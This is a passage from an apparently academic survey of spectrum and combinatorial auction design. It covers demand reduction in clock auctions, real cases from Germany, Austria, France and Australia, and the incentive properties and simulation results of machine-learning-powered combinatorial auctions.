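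Four bidders who can each use half the supply meet the condition. The two with the highest values take everything, and the third sets the price but wins nothing, so no winner can lower the price by bidding less. If each could use only 40%, the top two would take 80% and the third would get the remaining 20%. The third bidder would lose its bid for the other 20% it could use. That losing bid could set the price it pays for what it wins, so it would bid less than its true value there.

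This also rules out truthful bidding as an ex-post equilibrium in all the other cases, because it would then also be an efficient Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

In the two-unit example, honest bidding is no longer an equilibrium if bidders value the second unit less than the first. The only symmetric equilibrium in which bids rise with values then yields zero revenue.

More competitors weaken the incentive without removing it. Ausubel and colleagues work out a case with $n$ identical bidders, where $n$ is at least three and each bidder's marginal value for a quantity $q$ is $v - \rho q$. In the only equilibrium with straight-line bids, each bids

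$$v - \frac{n-1}{n-2}\,\rho q.$$

As quantity rises, bids fall twice as fast as true values with three bidders, but only 10% faster with twelve. The understatement grows with quantity, so when bidders differ, large bidders understate their values more than small ones do and lose units to small bidders who value them less. The target of predatory bids in the CCA understated its demand for a similar reason, since each extra unit raised the price of everything it bought.

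### Demand reduction in practice

The same incentive arises in the simultaneous multiple-round auctions that the CCA was meant to improve on, because similar licences usually sell for similar prices. Ausubel and colleagues think the incentive may be stronger there than in a sealed-bid auction, because bidders can use early bids to propose a division of the licences.

Germany's sale of ten mobile spectrum blocks in October 1999 lasted two rounds. The two main bidders used the first round to propose an even split and the second to accept it, and each won five blocks. In a 1994 American auction, the paging company PageNet cut its request from three large licences to two, although the price was still below what the third was worth to it. It expected that continuing to bid for three would raise the price of all three.

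Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended Germany's 3G auction of August 2000 quickly after round 127 by asking for two blocks instead of three. It kept asking for three for about 40 more rounds, then bought two anyway and paid about 2 billion dollars extra. Austria held a similar auction three months later with nearly the same bidders. All but one of them reduced their demand at the first opportunity, and the auction ended after 14 rounds at prices 15% above the opening level.

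Of these cases, PageNet's is the best evidence of motive, because we know the company's reasoning. A quick ending can also mean that the bidders didn't want more. Ausubel and colleagues do not conclude that sellers should abandon uniform prices. Bidders find them fair and easy to understand. Also, when large bidders hold back, smaller rivals get more, which may strengthen competition after the auction.

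### The French 5G auction and the best reply to honest rivals

According to Arcep's *Auction for the award of 3.4* (2020), a press release from the French telecoms regulator, four operators competed for 11 blocks of spectrum. Together they asked for 13 blocks at €85 million per block in round 4, and still asked for 13 at €111 million in round 12. By round 17, Orange had cut its request from five blocks to four, and Bouygues Telecom had cut its request from three to two. The auction ended at €126 million per block.

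If Orange had asked for three blocks in round 4, it would have ended the auction and paid €255 million. Instead it paid €504 million for four, so in effect the fourth block cost it €249 million. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the block was worth to Orange and what it could have known in round 4 about how long the others would hold out.

Zeroual and colleagues calculate how a bidder should best handle that uncertainty if its rivals bid straightforwardly, but they leave open what happens in equilibrium. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that equilibrium strategies in auctions of several units are typically intractable because each bidder has a separate private value for every unit.

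In the model, $m$ identical blocks are for sale at a price that rises by a fixed step, and bidders may never increase their requests. After each round the auctioneer announces total demand. The bidder knows its own values but only a probability distribution over its rivals' values. A straightforward bidder asks for every block worth more to it than the current price, so straightforward rivals together request the same number of blocks as one large straightforward bidder would.

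Suppose the bidder asked for $k$ blocks in the last round, at price $p$, and its rivals asked for $\delta$ in total. If $k + \delta \le m$, the auction is over and the bidder's profit is $v(k) - kp$. Otherwise it chooses a new request $u$, no larger than $k$, to maximise its expected profit:

$$W_t(k,\delta) = \max_{u \le k} \sum_{\delta'} P_t(\delta' \mid \delta)\, W_{t+1}(u, \delta').$$

Here $W_t(k,\delta)$ is the expected profit at round $t$ under the best plan, and $P_t(\delta' \mid \delta)$ is the probability that the rivals' next request is $\delta'$. A computer can solve this by starting at a price too high for the bidder to want anything and working backwards. The method assumes the rivals' next request depends only on their current one. Zeroual and colleagues prove this for the two value distributions they use, but it would not hold for every distribution.

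A bidder's best reply never asks for more than straightforward bidding would. If a plan asked for more, reducing the request to the straightforward amount would end the auction no later and give the bidder the most profitable quantity at the final price.

Zeroual and colleagues prove that the expected gain from this strategy does not fall if the bidder's rivals ask for less than straightforward bidding requires, for example because they are all using the same strategy. Lower demand from rivals ends the auction sooner and at a lower price. The proof also assumes that higher demand from rivals in one round makes high demand in the next more likely. The result doesn't cover rivals who exaggerate their demand, and it doesn't show that the strategy is still the best one when rivals deviate.

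To measure what the strategy is worth, Zeroual and colleagues simulated auctions with 11 blocks, an opening price of 70 and steps of 3, similar to the French sale. They ran 10,000 auctions for each of 12 settings and compared the results with those of a fully informed bidder. Such a bidder can work out the price at which its rivals would leave it one block, two blocks and so on, and ask for the most profitable quantity from the start.

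The best reply earned 91–95% of the fully informed bidder's average gain, and matched that bidder's gain exactly in about half to three-fifths of the auctions. Straightforward bidding earned about 88%. Switching from straightforward bidding to the best reply would therefore increase a bidder's gain by roughly 7%, far less than in the two-licence example, where straightforward bidding earned 4 out of a possible 10. This suggests that straightforward bidding is not an equilibrium, but a company with little idea of its rivals' values might reasonably ignore the difference. Zeroual and colleagues acknowledge that information about rivals' values is hard to get, and that companies may revise their own values during the auction.

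They have not established whether the best-reply strategy is itself an equilibrium, and their simulations measure one bidder's profit, not efficiency. Other researchers have let software bidders learn by trial and error in clock auctions, which avoids assuming that rivals bid truthfully.

### Several types of licence

A companion paper, *Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025), studies auctions with a separate clock for each type of licence. Bidders may not increase the total number of licences they ask for. In its model, one bidder knows its rivals' values, and the rivals bid straightforwardly.

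If the rivals regard the licences as substitutes, it is optimal for the informed bidder to pick one bundle and ask for it from the start. Raising the price of one type of licence never reduces the rivals' demand for the other types, so higher prices now never lead to lower prices later. The bidder therefore gains nothing by asking for licences it doesn't intend to buy.

Complements change this. In an example by Zeroual and colleagues, a rival values item 1 at 1, item 2 at 2 and the pair at 5, while the informed bidder wants only item 1. At the paper's opening prices, the informed bidder saves one price step by temporarily bidding on item 2, but the saving can be much larger if both prices start at zero.

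1. If the bidder asks for item 1 throughout, the price rises to 3, because adding item 1 to item 2 is worth 3 to the rival.
2. Suppose the bidder instead asks for item 2 first. The rival keeps asking for both until the price of item 2 passes 4, then asks only for item 1.
3. In that same round, the bidder switches to item 1. Its price rises from 0 to about 1, where the rival drops out.

The bidder has saved about 2 by making the rival's pair too expensive. Item 2 goes unsold, although the rival valued it at 2. Only a bidder with very good information could risk this, because a bidder who switches even one round late has to buy item 2 for about 4.

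The paper illustrates its results with a simplified version of a 2017 Australian auction, in which two operators, TPG and Vodafone, bid for two types of licence with two lots of each. In the real auction, TPG won both lots of the first type and Vodafone won both lots of the second. The average price rose from A$765,000 to about A$1.2 million for the first type and from about A$906,000 to A$3.5 million for the second. If each company had asked from the start only for what it won, these lots would have sold at their opening prices.

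Zeroual and colleagues drew random values consistent with the final result and calculated what each company could have earned if it had full information and its rival bid straightforwardly. Vodafone's profit would have been about A$4.5 million, compared with A$3.9 million at the actual final prices. TPG could have made about A$2 million, nearly twice its profit at those prices, by asking for one lot instead of two.

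If both had followed these plans, the auction would have ended immediately with one lot unsold. TPG could have done better by asking for that lot too, so the two plans are not an equilibrium. The values are invented, so the example cannot show whether either company actually bid too much or held back.

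## Machine-learned queries: how a bidder can influence them and when truth is an equilibrium

In each round of a clock auction, the auctioneer asks bidders what they want at given prices, which is called a demand query. Brero and colleagues designed the machine learning-powered combinatorial auction (MLCA), in which the auctioneer asks value queries ("what is this bundle worth to you?") instead of quoting prices, and uses machine learning to decide which bundles to ask about.

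Truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium of MLCA if a bidder cannot influence the total value the auctioneer finds in that bidder's marginal economy, and if truthful bidding always leads to an efficient allocation. Either assumption can fail, because a bidder's answers affect what the auctioneer next asks that bidder and its rivals.

### How MLCA chooses its questions

The auction has six steps.

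1. Each bidder may submit a limited number of push bids, which are values for bundles nobody has asked about. The auctioneer then asks each bidder to value some randomly chosen bundles, about 50 in the simulated auctions, with a different selection for each bidder.
2. For each bidder separately, a learning algorithm fits a valuation to the values that bidder has reported. This learned valuation gives an estimate $\tilde v_i(S)$ for every bundle $S$.
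3. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total learned value, $\sum_i \tilde v_i(x_i)$, and asks each bidder for the value of the bundle it would get there. If a bidder has already reported that bundle, the auctioneer solves the problem again, allowing only new bundles for that bidder.
4. The auctioneer does the same for the marginal economies. It leaves out one bidder, along with everything that bidder has reported, finds the best predicted allocation among the others, and asks them about their bundles in it.
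5. The algorithm refits the learned valuations to the new answers, and the process repeats until each bidder has answered a fixed number of questions, such as 500.
6. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total *reported* value and computes VCG payments from the reported values.

With linear regression, the simplest learning algorithm, a bidder's estimated value for a bundle is the sum of one number for each item in it. If a bidder has reported 1 for item X and 10 for the pair X and Y, the estimate for Y is 9. The auctioneer asks each bidder about its bundle in a single complete allocation, so that all the bundles can be awarded together. If it asked each bidder about its favourite bundle instead, it would learn values for many bundles that could not all be part of one outcome.

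In each round of the basic version, a bidder answers one question from the main economy and one from every other bidder's marginal economy, though the auctioneer can ask fewer. According to *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024), which builds on MLCA, three out of four questions come from marginal economies.

The learned valuations are used only to choose which bundles to ask bidders about. A bidder cannot win a bundle for which it never reported a value, however high the estimated value. Brero, Lubin and Seuken used learned values to choose the final allocation in an earlier design, but dropped this in *Combinatorial Auctions via Machine Learning-based Preference Elicitation* (2018). Unless the learning algorithm fits all reported values exactly, a bidder might have to pay more than its reported value, or their limit on the gain from lying would no longer hold.

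### Two ways to gain from a lie

Let $x^*$ be the final allocation and $x^{-i}$ the best allocation of reported bundles without bidder $i$. As in the sealed VCG auction, bidder $i$'s profit is

$$u_i = \underbrace{v_i(x^*_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*_j)}_{W:\ \text{main economy}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^{-i}_j)}_{W_{-i}:\ \text{marginal economy}}.$$

In the sealed auction, bidder $i$ cannot affect $W_{-i}$. In MLCA it can, because it can influence which questions its rivals answer, even if they answer truthfully. Bidder $i$ can therefore gain by leading the auctioneer to a better allocation in the main economy, which raises $W$, or by keeping the auctioneer from finding a good allocation in the marginal economy, which lowers $W_{-i}$.

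An example adapted from Brero and colleagues shows how a lie can raise $W$. Bidder 1 values item X at 2, item Y at 1.1 and the pair at 2. Bidder 2 values each item at 1 and the pair at 2. Bidder 2 has truthfully reported its values for Y and the pair, and bidder 1 is about to report its value for Y. Each bidder will then answer one more question, drawn from the main economy. The auctioneer uses linear regression, which assigns a value of zero to any item missing from all of a bidder's reports.

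| | Bidder 1 reports 1.1 for Y | Bidder 1 reports 0.9 for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best predicted allocation | Y to bidder 1, X to bidder 2 | Both items to bidder 2 |
| Last question to bidder 1 | The pair | X |
| Last question to bidder 2 | X | X |
| Final allocation | Y to bidder 1, X to bidder 2 | X to bidder 1, Y to bidder 2 |
| Total true value | 2.1 | 3 |
| Bidder 1 pays | 1 | 1 |
| Bidder 1's profit | 0.1 | 1 |

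If bidder 1 is honest, the best predicted allocation gives it Y, which it has already valued, so the auctioneer looks for the best allocation that gives it something new. Giving it the pair has a predicted total of 1.1. Giving it X and bidder 2 Y has a predicted total of only 1, because the estimate of bidder 1's value for X is zero. The auctioneer therefore asks about the pair and never learns that X is worth 2 to bidder 1. Reporting 0.9 for Y lowers the prediction for the pair to 0.9, so the auctioneer asks about X instead. (The example as Brero and colleagues printed it omits bidder 2's report on Y. Without that report, the auctioneer could not give Y alone to bidder 2, and the lie would earn nothing.)

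The lie raises efficiency from 70% to 100%, much as lying raised it under the greedy rule. Bidder 1 needs precise information to profit from the lie. If bidder 2 valued Y at 0.85 and the pair at 1.85, the auctioneer would ask about the pair even after the lie. Bidder 1 would then win the pair for 1.85 and make a profit of 0.15, but it would have made 0.25 by bidding truthfully.

A lie can also lower $W_{-i}$ without changing the allocation. Suppose bidder 1 wants only Y and values it at 3, while bidder 2 still values each item at 1 and the pair at 2. Bidder 2 has reported only its value for X, so its estimated value for Y is zero. Bidder 1 has truthfully reported 3 for Y and must now report a value for X. Each bidder again has one main-economy question left.

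If bidder 1 truthfully reports 0 for X, the auctioneer uses bidder 2's last question to ask about the pair, and bidder 2 answers 2. Bidder 1 wins Y and pays 2 − 1 = 1. If bidder 1 instead reports 1.5 for X, the best predicted allocation that gives bidder 2 a bundle it hasn't been asked about is X for bidder 1 and Y for bidder 2. The auctioneer therefore asks bidder 2 about Y and never learns bidder 2's value for the pair. Bidder 1 still wins Y, since that allocation has the highest reported total, but now pays 1 − 1 = 0. The lie raises bidder 1's profit from 2 to 3, and the seller loses the difference.

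### When honesty is an equilibrium

Brero and colleagues rule out these gains with one assumption each.

**Assumption 1.** If all other bidders are truthful, the total value of bidder $i$'s marginal economy does not depend on bidder $i$'s reports.

**Assumption 2.** If all bidders are truthful, the auction finds an efficient allocation.

Proposition 3 of Brero and colleagues uses only Assumption 1 and establishes a property they call social welfare alignment: when the other bidders are truthful, bidder $i$ can increase its profit only by increasing the total value of the final allocation. By Assumption 1, bidder $i$'s reports cannot change $W_{-i}$, so any gain must come from $W$, which is the total true value of the final allocation when the others are truthful.

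Under the second assumption, which Proposition 4 adds, truthful bidding is an ex-post Nash equilibrium. If everyone is truthful, $W$ is already the highest total value that any allocation could have. Bidder $i$ therefore cannot raise $W$ by deviating, and by Proposition 3 that is the only way to gain.

This proof is shorter than the general argument for iterative VCG auctions and places fewer requirements on the auction's rules. The auctioneer doesn't need to check that a bidder's answers fit some valuation, because no sequence of answers can produce more than the highest possible total. The payments also don't have to equal the VCG payments. If the auctioneer overlooks a good allocation in a bidder's marginal economy, the bidder pays less than its VCG payment. Such oversights give the bidder no reason to lie as long as it cannot cause them.

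Proposition 3 alone would not be enough. *iMLCA* (2020), which adapts the auction to let bidders answer with a range instead of an exact value, points out that a bidder might lead the auctioneer to a better allocation by accident. Assumption 2 rules this out because it leaves no better allocation to find.

### Can a bidder influence its own marginal economy?

Bidder 1's false value for X worked because the auctioneer asked no questions about the marginal economy without bidder 1. In that economy, the best predicted allocation with a new bundle for bidder 2 gives it the pair, whatever bidder 1 has reported. One question there would therefore have revealed bidder 2's value of 2 for the pair, and bidder 1 would have paid 1 despite its lie.

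This is why MLCA asks about marginal economies in every round, which makes Assumption 1 more plausible but does not guarantee it. Bidder 1's reports help determine the best predicted allocation in the main economy, and hence some of the questions its rivals receive. The rivals' answers are then used to learn their valuations, and these learned valuations determine later questions about bidder 1's marginal economy. The auctioneer also uses all of the rivals' answers, including those to main-economy questions, to compute $W_{-i}$ at the end.

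If the auctioneer were certain to find the best allocation in every marginal economy, Assumption 1 would hold because $W_{-i}$ would depend only on the rivals' true values. Otherwise, the auctioneer has to prevent bidder $i$'s reports from influencing the questions that determine $W_{-i}$.

The 2018 auction, called the pseudo-VCG mechanism, does this by construction. It runs the whole series of questions once with all the bidders and once without each bidder in turn. The auctioneer bases bidder $i$'s payment on the allocation found in the run without bidder $i$. Bidder $i$'s reports can't influence that run, so if the other bidders are honest, $W_{-i}$ is the same whatever bidder $i$ does.

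However, this takes $n + 1$ runs for $n$ bidders, so the number of questions grows with the number of bidders. Brero and colleagues reduce the number of runs by leaving out groups of bidders instead of individuals, but leaving out an important group can make the remaining bidders' total value, and hence the payments, very low. If the final allocation gives the other bidders more value than the separate run found for them, bidder $i$'s payment is negative and the seller must pay bidder $i$. Setting a minimum payment of zero prevents this but slightly weakens the incentive to be honest.

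MLCA pools the answers from all economies, which makes better use of a limited number of questions but gives up the guarantee. A bidder can still influence its rivals' learned valuations only indirectly, because the algorithm fits each rival's valuation to that rival's own reports. *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants* (Maruo and Kashima, 2024) proposes sharing information between the learned valuations, so that a bidder's reports also help predict the values of similar bidders. *Prices, Bids, Values* notes that this would give bidders a more direct way to influence their rivals' models, and recommends considering the effect on incentives carefully.

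### How accurate the predictions have to be

Assumption 2 depends on how well the algorithm predicts values that bidders have not reported. Let $V(x)$ be the true total value of an allocation $x$ and $\tilde V(x)$ its predicted total. Let $x^e$ be an efficient allocation and $\tilde x$ the one with the highest predicted total. The value lost by choosing $\tilde x$ is

$$V(x^e) - V(\tilde x) = \big[V(x^e) - \tilde V(x^e)\big] + \big[\tilde V(x^e) - \tilde V(\tilde x)\big] + \big[\tilde V(\tilde x) - V(\tilde x)\big].$$

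The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\tilde x$ has the highest predicted total. The other two brackets are prediction errors for $x^e$ and $\tilde x$. If the error for each of $n$ bidders is at most $\delta_1$ on its bundle in $\tilde x$ and at most $\delta_2$ on its bundle in $x^e$, the loss is at most $n(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$. The auctioneer asks about every bundle in $\tilde x$, so if bidders are honest, the final allocation is at least as good as $\tilde x$ and its loss has the same bound.

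Errors elsewhere don't affect this bound. In the example where bidder 1 gained by reporting 0.9 for Y, the predictions under truthful reporting were exact for $\tilde x$ but 2 too low for the efficient allocation, because the estimate of bidder 1's value for X was zero. The actual loss was 0.9.

The auctioneer's questions tend to correct overestimates, because a bundle with an inflated estimate is likely to appear in the best predicted allocation, and the auctioneer then asks about it. The auctioneer may never ask about an underestimated bundle. In the 2018 auction, the auctioneer stops asking questions once the bidders have valued every bundle in the best predicted allocation. If the learned valuations also fit all reported values exactly, the loss is at most the amount by which they underestimate the value of the efficient allocation.

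Nobody can check this during the auction, because neither the auctioneer nor the bidders know the efficient allocation. An auctioneer can test a learning algorithm on data from earlier sales, but future bidders may have different kinds of valuations. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help either. Earlier predictions determine which bundles to ask about, so the bundles are not a random sample, and Brero and colleagues note that learning errors may then persist as data accumulate.

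The choice of algorithm matters too. Linear regression cannot represent complements or substitutes. Brero and colleagues mainly use a quadratic model, which adds a number for every pair of items. They prove that it can exactly represent a standard test model in which a bidder's value is the sum of its single-item values, plus 20% of that sum for each licence of interest beyond the first. More flexible models can represent any valuation, but they make it much slower to find the best predicted allocation, which the auctioneer has to do hundreds of times in an auction.

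For an ex-post equilibrium, Assumption 2 must hold for *every* set of valuations the bidders might have. Nisan and Segal's communication bound rules this out if the valuations are unrestricted and each bidder answers only 500 questions about 98 licences. Proposition 4 can therefore apply only where the possible valuations have a structure that the algorithm is certain to learn well enough, and good average results in simulations cannot establish this certainty.

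### Small errors and approximate equilibrium

Suppose both assumptions hold only approximately. Honesty earns bidder $i$ a profit of $W - W_{-i}$, and some lie earns it $W' - W'_{-i}$. If the other bidders are truthful, $W'$ cannot exceed the highest possible total $V(x^e)$. The gain from the lie is therefore at most

$$\big[V(x^e) - W\big] + \big[W_{-i} - W'_{-i}\big].$$

The first bracket is the value the auction misses under honest bidding, and the second is how much the lie lowers the marginal economy's value. The brackets were 0.9 and 0 when bidder 1 reported 0.9 for Y, and 0 and 1 when it reported 1.5 for X. In both cases the bidder gained their full sum.

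If the two brackets never sum to more than $\varepsilon$, truthful bidding is an approximate ex-post equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying. The 2018 auction makes the second bracket zero, so the learning-error bound also limits the gain from lying. This limit applies even to a bidder who knows its rivals' values and strategies and every random number the auctioneer will use.

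Brero and colleagues concede that this limit is fairly weak in practice, because it depends on the total value of all the items, not on what is at stake for one bidder. Suppose honest bidding achieves 99% efficiency and the highest possible total value is 1,000. The limit is then 10. A gain of 10 matters little to a bidder with a profit of 200, but it would raise a small bidder's profit from 2 to 12. The calculation also assumes that the other bidders are exactly truthful. If several of them pursue small gains at once, their combined effect on the questions could be larger, and the limit does not cover that case.

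Another way to make lies unprofitable is to limit each bidder's influence on the outcome. *Differentially Private Machine Learning-powered Combinatorial Auction Design* (2024) proposes adding randomness to MLCA so that one bidder's reports can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. A parameter $\varepsilon$ controls the size of this change, and the resulting auction is "$2\varepsilon$-truthful". The incentive to lie disappears as the number of bidders $n$ grows, but the paper guarantees a near-optimal outcome as well only if the number of items grows more slowly than $n/(\log n)^2$. Large spectrum auctions are far from having so many bidders relative to items. The simulated version of Canada's 2014 sale has 98 items and only ten bidders.

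### What push bids can and cannot fix

If bidder 1 knows that X is its best item, it can submit a push bid of 2 for X at the start and answer every later question honestly. It then wins X for 1, for a profit of 1, the same as it made by lying about Y. Brero and colleagues argue that this makes such lies unnecessary, much as Nisan and Ronen's appeals did. An honest push bid is also safer. If bidder 2's values were 0.85 for Y and 1.85 for the pair, understating Y would cost bidder 1 money, while the push bid would still earn it a profit of 1.

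But a bidder can push only its own values, and the error may be in the prediction of another bidder's values. In an example from the 2018 paper, there are two items, X and Y. Bidder 1 values X, Y and the pair at 0.5 each. Bidder 2 values X at 0, Y at 2 and the pair at 2, but has reported only its value for the pair, so linear regression assigns 1 to each item. If bidder 1 is honest, the best predicted allocation gives both items to bidder 2, the auctioneer stops asking questions, and bidder 1 gets nothing. If bidder 1 falsely reports 1.1 for X, the best predicted allocation gives X to bidder 1 and Y to bidder 2. The auctioneer therefore asks bidder 2 about Y and learns that bidder 2 values it at 2. Bidder 1 wins X and pays nothing, for a profit of 0.5.

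An honest push bid of 0.5 for X would not have had this effect, because the estimate of bidder 2's value for X would still have been 1. Bidder 2 could have solved the problem by pushing its own value of 2 for Y, which would have saved it the 0.5 it otherwise pays for the pair. That saving gives it a reason to do so, but it would need to realise that its report on the pair had led to a wrong estimate of its values. MLCA avoids this particular problem by always making a new query, provided it has queries left.

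Bidders can submit only a limited number of push bids and must choose which bundles to use them on before they see any questions. Any selection counts as truthful as long as the values are true, and if Assumption 2 holds, every selection leads to an efficient allocation. If it does not hold, some truthful selections earn more than others. Truthful push bids can also mislead the learning algorithm because bidders do not choose them at random, so Brero and colleagues suggest weighting them differently from other reports.

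### Hiding the questions

The auctioneer never tells bidders which questions their rivals received or how those rivals answered. It also shuffles each bidder's list of questions in every round, so that the bidder cannot easily tell which ones concern the main economy. These measures and the random questions at the start make the effect of a lie very hard to predict. Brero and colleagues conclude that a rational bidder should be honest, because successfully manipulating its marginal economy would require practically complete information about the other bidders and the auctioneer's calculations.

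In *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment*, Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2022) modify MLCA so that the auctioneer deliberately asks about bundles whose values are uncertain. They suggest that this extra exploration makes it even harder for a bidder to prevent the auctioneer from asking its rivals about certain bundles.

Hiding the questions makes a profitable lie hard to find, but the ex-post standard requires that no such lie exists. If bidder 1 learned everyone's values and questions after the auction, it would still wish it had reported 0.9 for Y. The argument from secrecy is closer to Bayes–Nash equilibrium, because it depends on what bidders know and believe. Brero and colleagues have not proved that truthful bidding is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium either. They regarded a full equilibrium analysis of MLCA as beyond the methods available when they wrote, and instead tested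 particular lies in simulations.

### Spite, collusion and core payments

Both propositions concern a single bidder who cares only about its own profit. Brero and colleagues acknowledge that MLCA, like VCG, is vulnerable to bidders who collude or want their rivals to pay more. They leave a comparison with the CCA to future research.

In the earlier example, A, B and G have values of 7, 6 and 8. By reporting 12 for the pair, G could raise what A and B pay and still lose. But MLCA has no clock phase from which G could learn that this is safe, so G has to report its value when the auctioneer asks, or push it at the start, without knowing that A and B will bid 13 together. The rules allow only one report per bundle, so G cannot wait for more information and then raise its bid. This makes spite riskier than in the CCA, though not impossible. A bidder may still learn something about its chances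 from the questions it receives, because each one concerns a bundle that it would win in some predicted allocation.

Secrecy protects less against collusion, because colluding bidders can share what they know. Two local bidders could still beat G by overbidding together, as in the sealed VCG auction, if each pushed a false value at the start.

Brero and colleagues also allow the auctioneer to replace the VCG payments with core-selecting ones, but their equilibrium proof then no longer applies, because a bidder's profit is not $W - W_{-i}$ under those payments. Even if the auctioneer has asked A, B and G every relevant question, so that both assumptions hold, A still pays less under the VCG-nearest rule if it understates its value. Better learning cannot remove this incentive, which comes entirely from the payment rule.

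The core conditions also cover only the bundles for which bidders have reported values. If the auctioneer never asks G about the pair, A and B win and pay nothing under either rule, even though G would have paid up to 8. G could report the missing value in a push bid, but it has no reason to, because it would still lose.

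## Do the assumptions behind machine-learning auctions hold? Simulations and later designs

Truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium of MLCA if no bidder can influence the value found in its own marginal economy (Assumption 1) and truthful bidding always produces an efficient allocation (Assumption 2). Brero and colleagues examined both assumptions in simulated spectrum auctions, where they knew every bidder's true valuation and could calculate the efficient allocation. Truthful bidding usually produced an efficient allocation in the two small markets, but regularly produced an inefficient one in the largest and most realistic market. It still does so in that market under newer designs.

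### Three simulated markets

The valuations came from the Spectrum Auction Test Suite, a program that draws them at random from several models.

In the Global Synergy Value Model (GSVM), seven bidders compete for 18 licences arranged in two circles. One large bidder is interested in two-thirds of them. Each extra licence that interests a bidder raises the value of its whole bundle by a fixed percentage, wherever that licence lies. GSVM is the test model whose values MLCA's quadratic learning algorithm can represent exactly.

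The Local Synergy Value Model (LSVM) also has 18 licences, but places them on a grid. Its six bidders care about neighbouring licences near a target location, and the extra value from adjacent licences follows an S-shaped curve as the cluster grows. An algorithm that only adds up numbers for items and pairs of items can't reproduce this curve exactly.

The Multi-Region Value Model (MRVM) imitates Canada's 2014 auction, with 98 licences in different regions and frequency bands. Its ten bidders are local, regional or national companies interested in a very large number of bundles.

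In MLCA, each bidder answered 100 questions in GSVM and 500 in the other two markets, and submitted no push bids. Brero and colleagues compared it with a simulated combinatorial clock auction (CCA) in which bidders answered honestly throughout the clock phase. They tried three rules for the CCA's final round, since theory offers little guidance on which bundles to bid on. Under the first, bidders added no bids. Under the second, they raised their clock bids to their true values. Under the third, they also bid their true values on up to 500 further bundles (100 in GSVM), chosen for their profit at the final clock prices. The table gives average efficiency over 100 sales, or 50 for MRVM.

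| Market | MLCA | CCA, no final bids | CCA, clock bids raised | CCA, many final bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 100.0% | 88.8% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| LSVM | 99.6% | 82.4% | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| MRVM | 96.4% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 94.2% |

The CCA does well in the small markets only if bidders put a lot of effort into their final bids. Many bidders in these markets want so few bundles that 100 or 500 bids describe their valuations almost completely. That many bids cannot do so in MRVM, where MLCA's lead of 2.2 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

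Bidders who add no final bids resemble the quiet bidders in Levin and Skrzypacz's model. In MRVM, efficiency is only one percentage point lower when bidders add no final bids than when they add many honest ones, but the seller's revenue under VCG payments falls from 30.0% to 17.4% of the highest possible total value. Revenue under MLCA is 40.5%, close to the 42.2% of a full VCG auction, probably because MLCA's queries cover the marginal economies that determine payments.

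### How often honest bidding is fully efficient

With honest bidders, MLCA found an efficient allocation in most GSVM and LSVM sales but not in most MRVM sales, the simulated sales that most resemble real ones. Efficiency in the MRVM sales averaged 96.4%, with a standard error of 0.13 points over 50 sales, so individual sales typically differed from the average by about 0.9 points. Full efficiency was 3.6 points above the average, nearly four times that distance, so Assumption 2 failed in almost every MRVM sale.

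The revenue figures suggest that MLCA also missed good allocations in the marginal economies. With $n$ bidders, adding up the payments gives

$$\text{revenue} = \sum_i W_{-i} - (n-1)\,W,$$

where $W$ is the total value found in the main economy and $W_{-i}$ the value found without bidder $i$. With ten bidders, a main economy 3.6 points below its maximum would by itself raise revenue by 32 points. MLCA's revenue was instead slightly below VCG's, so the marginal economies must have fallen short by about 3.4 points each on average. That doesn't prove that a bidder can influence them. But if MLCA always found their true maximum, no bidder could, and in MRVM that safeguard is missing.

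Some of the inefficiency comes from computing limits. In LSVM, a more flexible learning algorithm predicted values more accurately than the quadratic one but led to less efficient allocations (about 85% against 93% in the largest samples). The optimization software, limited to one minute per problem, ran out of time before finding the allocation with the highest predicted value. Brero and colleagues' bound on lost efficiency assumes that the auctioneer finds this allocation, so better predictions alone do not satisfy Assumption 2.

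*Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent auction, MLHCA, in which bidders answer 40 questions about prices and then up to 60 about values. In simulations with honest bidders, it was fully efficient in all 50 GSVM sales and in 49 of 50 LSVM sales. Average efficiency in LSVM was 99.96%, so the one sale that fell short lost about 2% of the possible value.

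Assumption 2 requires every sale to be efficient, and *Prices, Bids, Values* acknowledges that fifty successes in a row don't prove this. The failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

In MRVM, MLHCA lost 4.8% of the possible value. MLCA lost 3.6% but used five times as many questions. Earlier designs limited to 100 questions lost between 6.9% and 7.8%. Canada's auction raised 5.27 billion dollars, and the licences were presumably worth at least that much to the winners. A 4.8% loss on that scale would exceed 250 million dollars.

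Missing this much value also makes the limit on a bidder's gain from lying almost useless for small bidders. In the MRVM simulations of MLCA, the auction missed roughly 370 units of value per sale when bidders were honest. Average profit was 1,859 for a national bidder but only 14 for a regional one. Under the limit, a regional bidder could still multiply its profit many times over by lying, so Brero and colleagues looked for direct evidence of how much a bidder can gain that way.

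### A bidder with inside information

In the experiment, one bidder tries to lower the value of its own marginal economy while all the others are honest. This bidder follows a fixed rule each time the auctioneer asks about a bundle $b$.

1. It calculates $V_R$, the true value of the best allocation the auctioneer could choose from the bundles reported so far.
2. It calculates $V_T(b)$, the highest total value of any allocation that gives it $b$.
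3. If $V_T(b)$ is at least $V_R$, the bidder might win $b$, so it reports its true value.
4. Otherwise it reports

$$\hat v(b) = v(b) + z\,\big(V_R - V_T(b)\big), \qquad 0 \le z < 1.$$

If the bidder overstates its value by less than the difference in brackets, it cannot win the bundle. The bidder hopes the inflated report will distort the questions its rivals receive, as happened when bidder 1 reported 1.5 for item X, which was worth nothing to it. No real bidder could follow this rule, because both calculations require the rivals' true valuations.

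In this experiment, "25% overbidding" means the bidder adds a quarter of the safety margin, not a quarter of its value. The table shows averages for a national bidder over 50 MRVM auctions.

| Share of margin added | Total value $W$ | Marginal economy $W_{-i}$ | Bidder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest) | 9,863 | 8,004 | 1,859 |
| 25% | 9,887 | 8,003 | 1,883 |
| 50% | 9,843 | 7,981 | 1,862 |
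| 75% | 9,834 | 7,984 | 1,850 |
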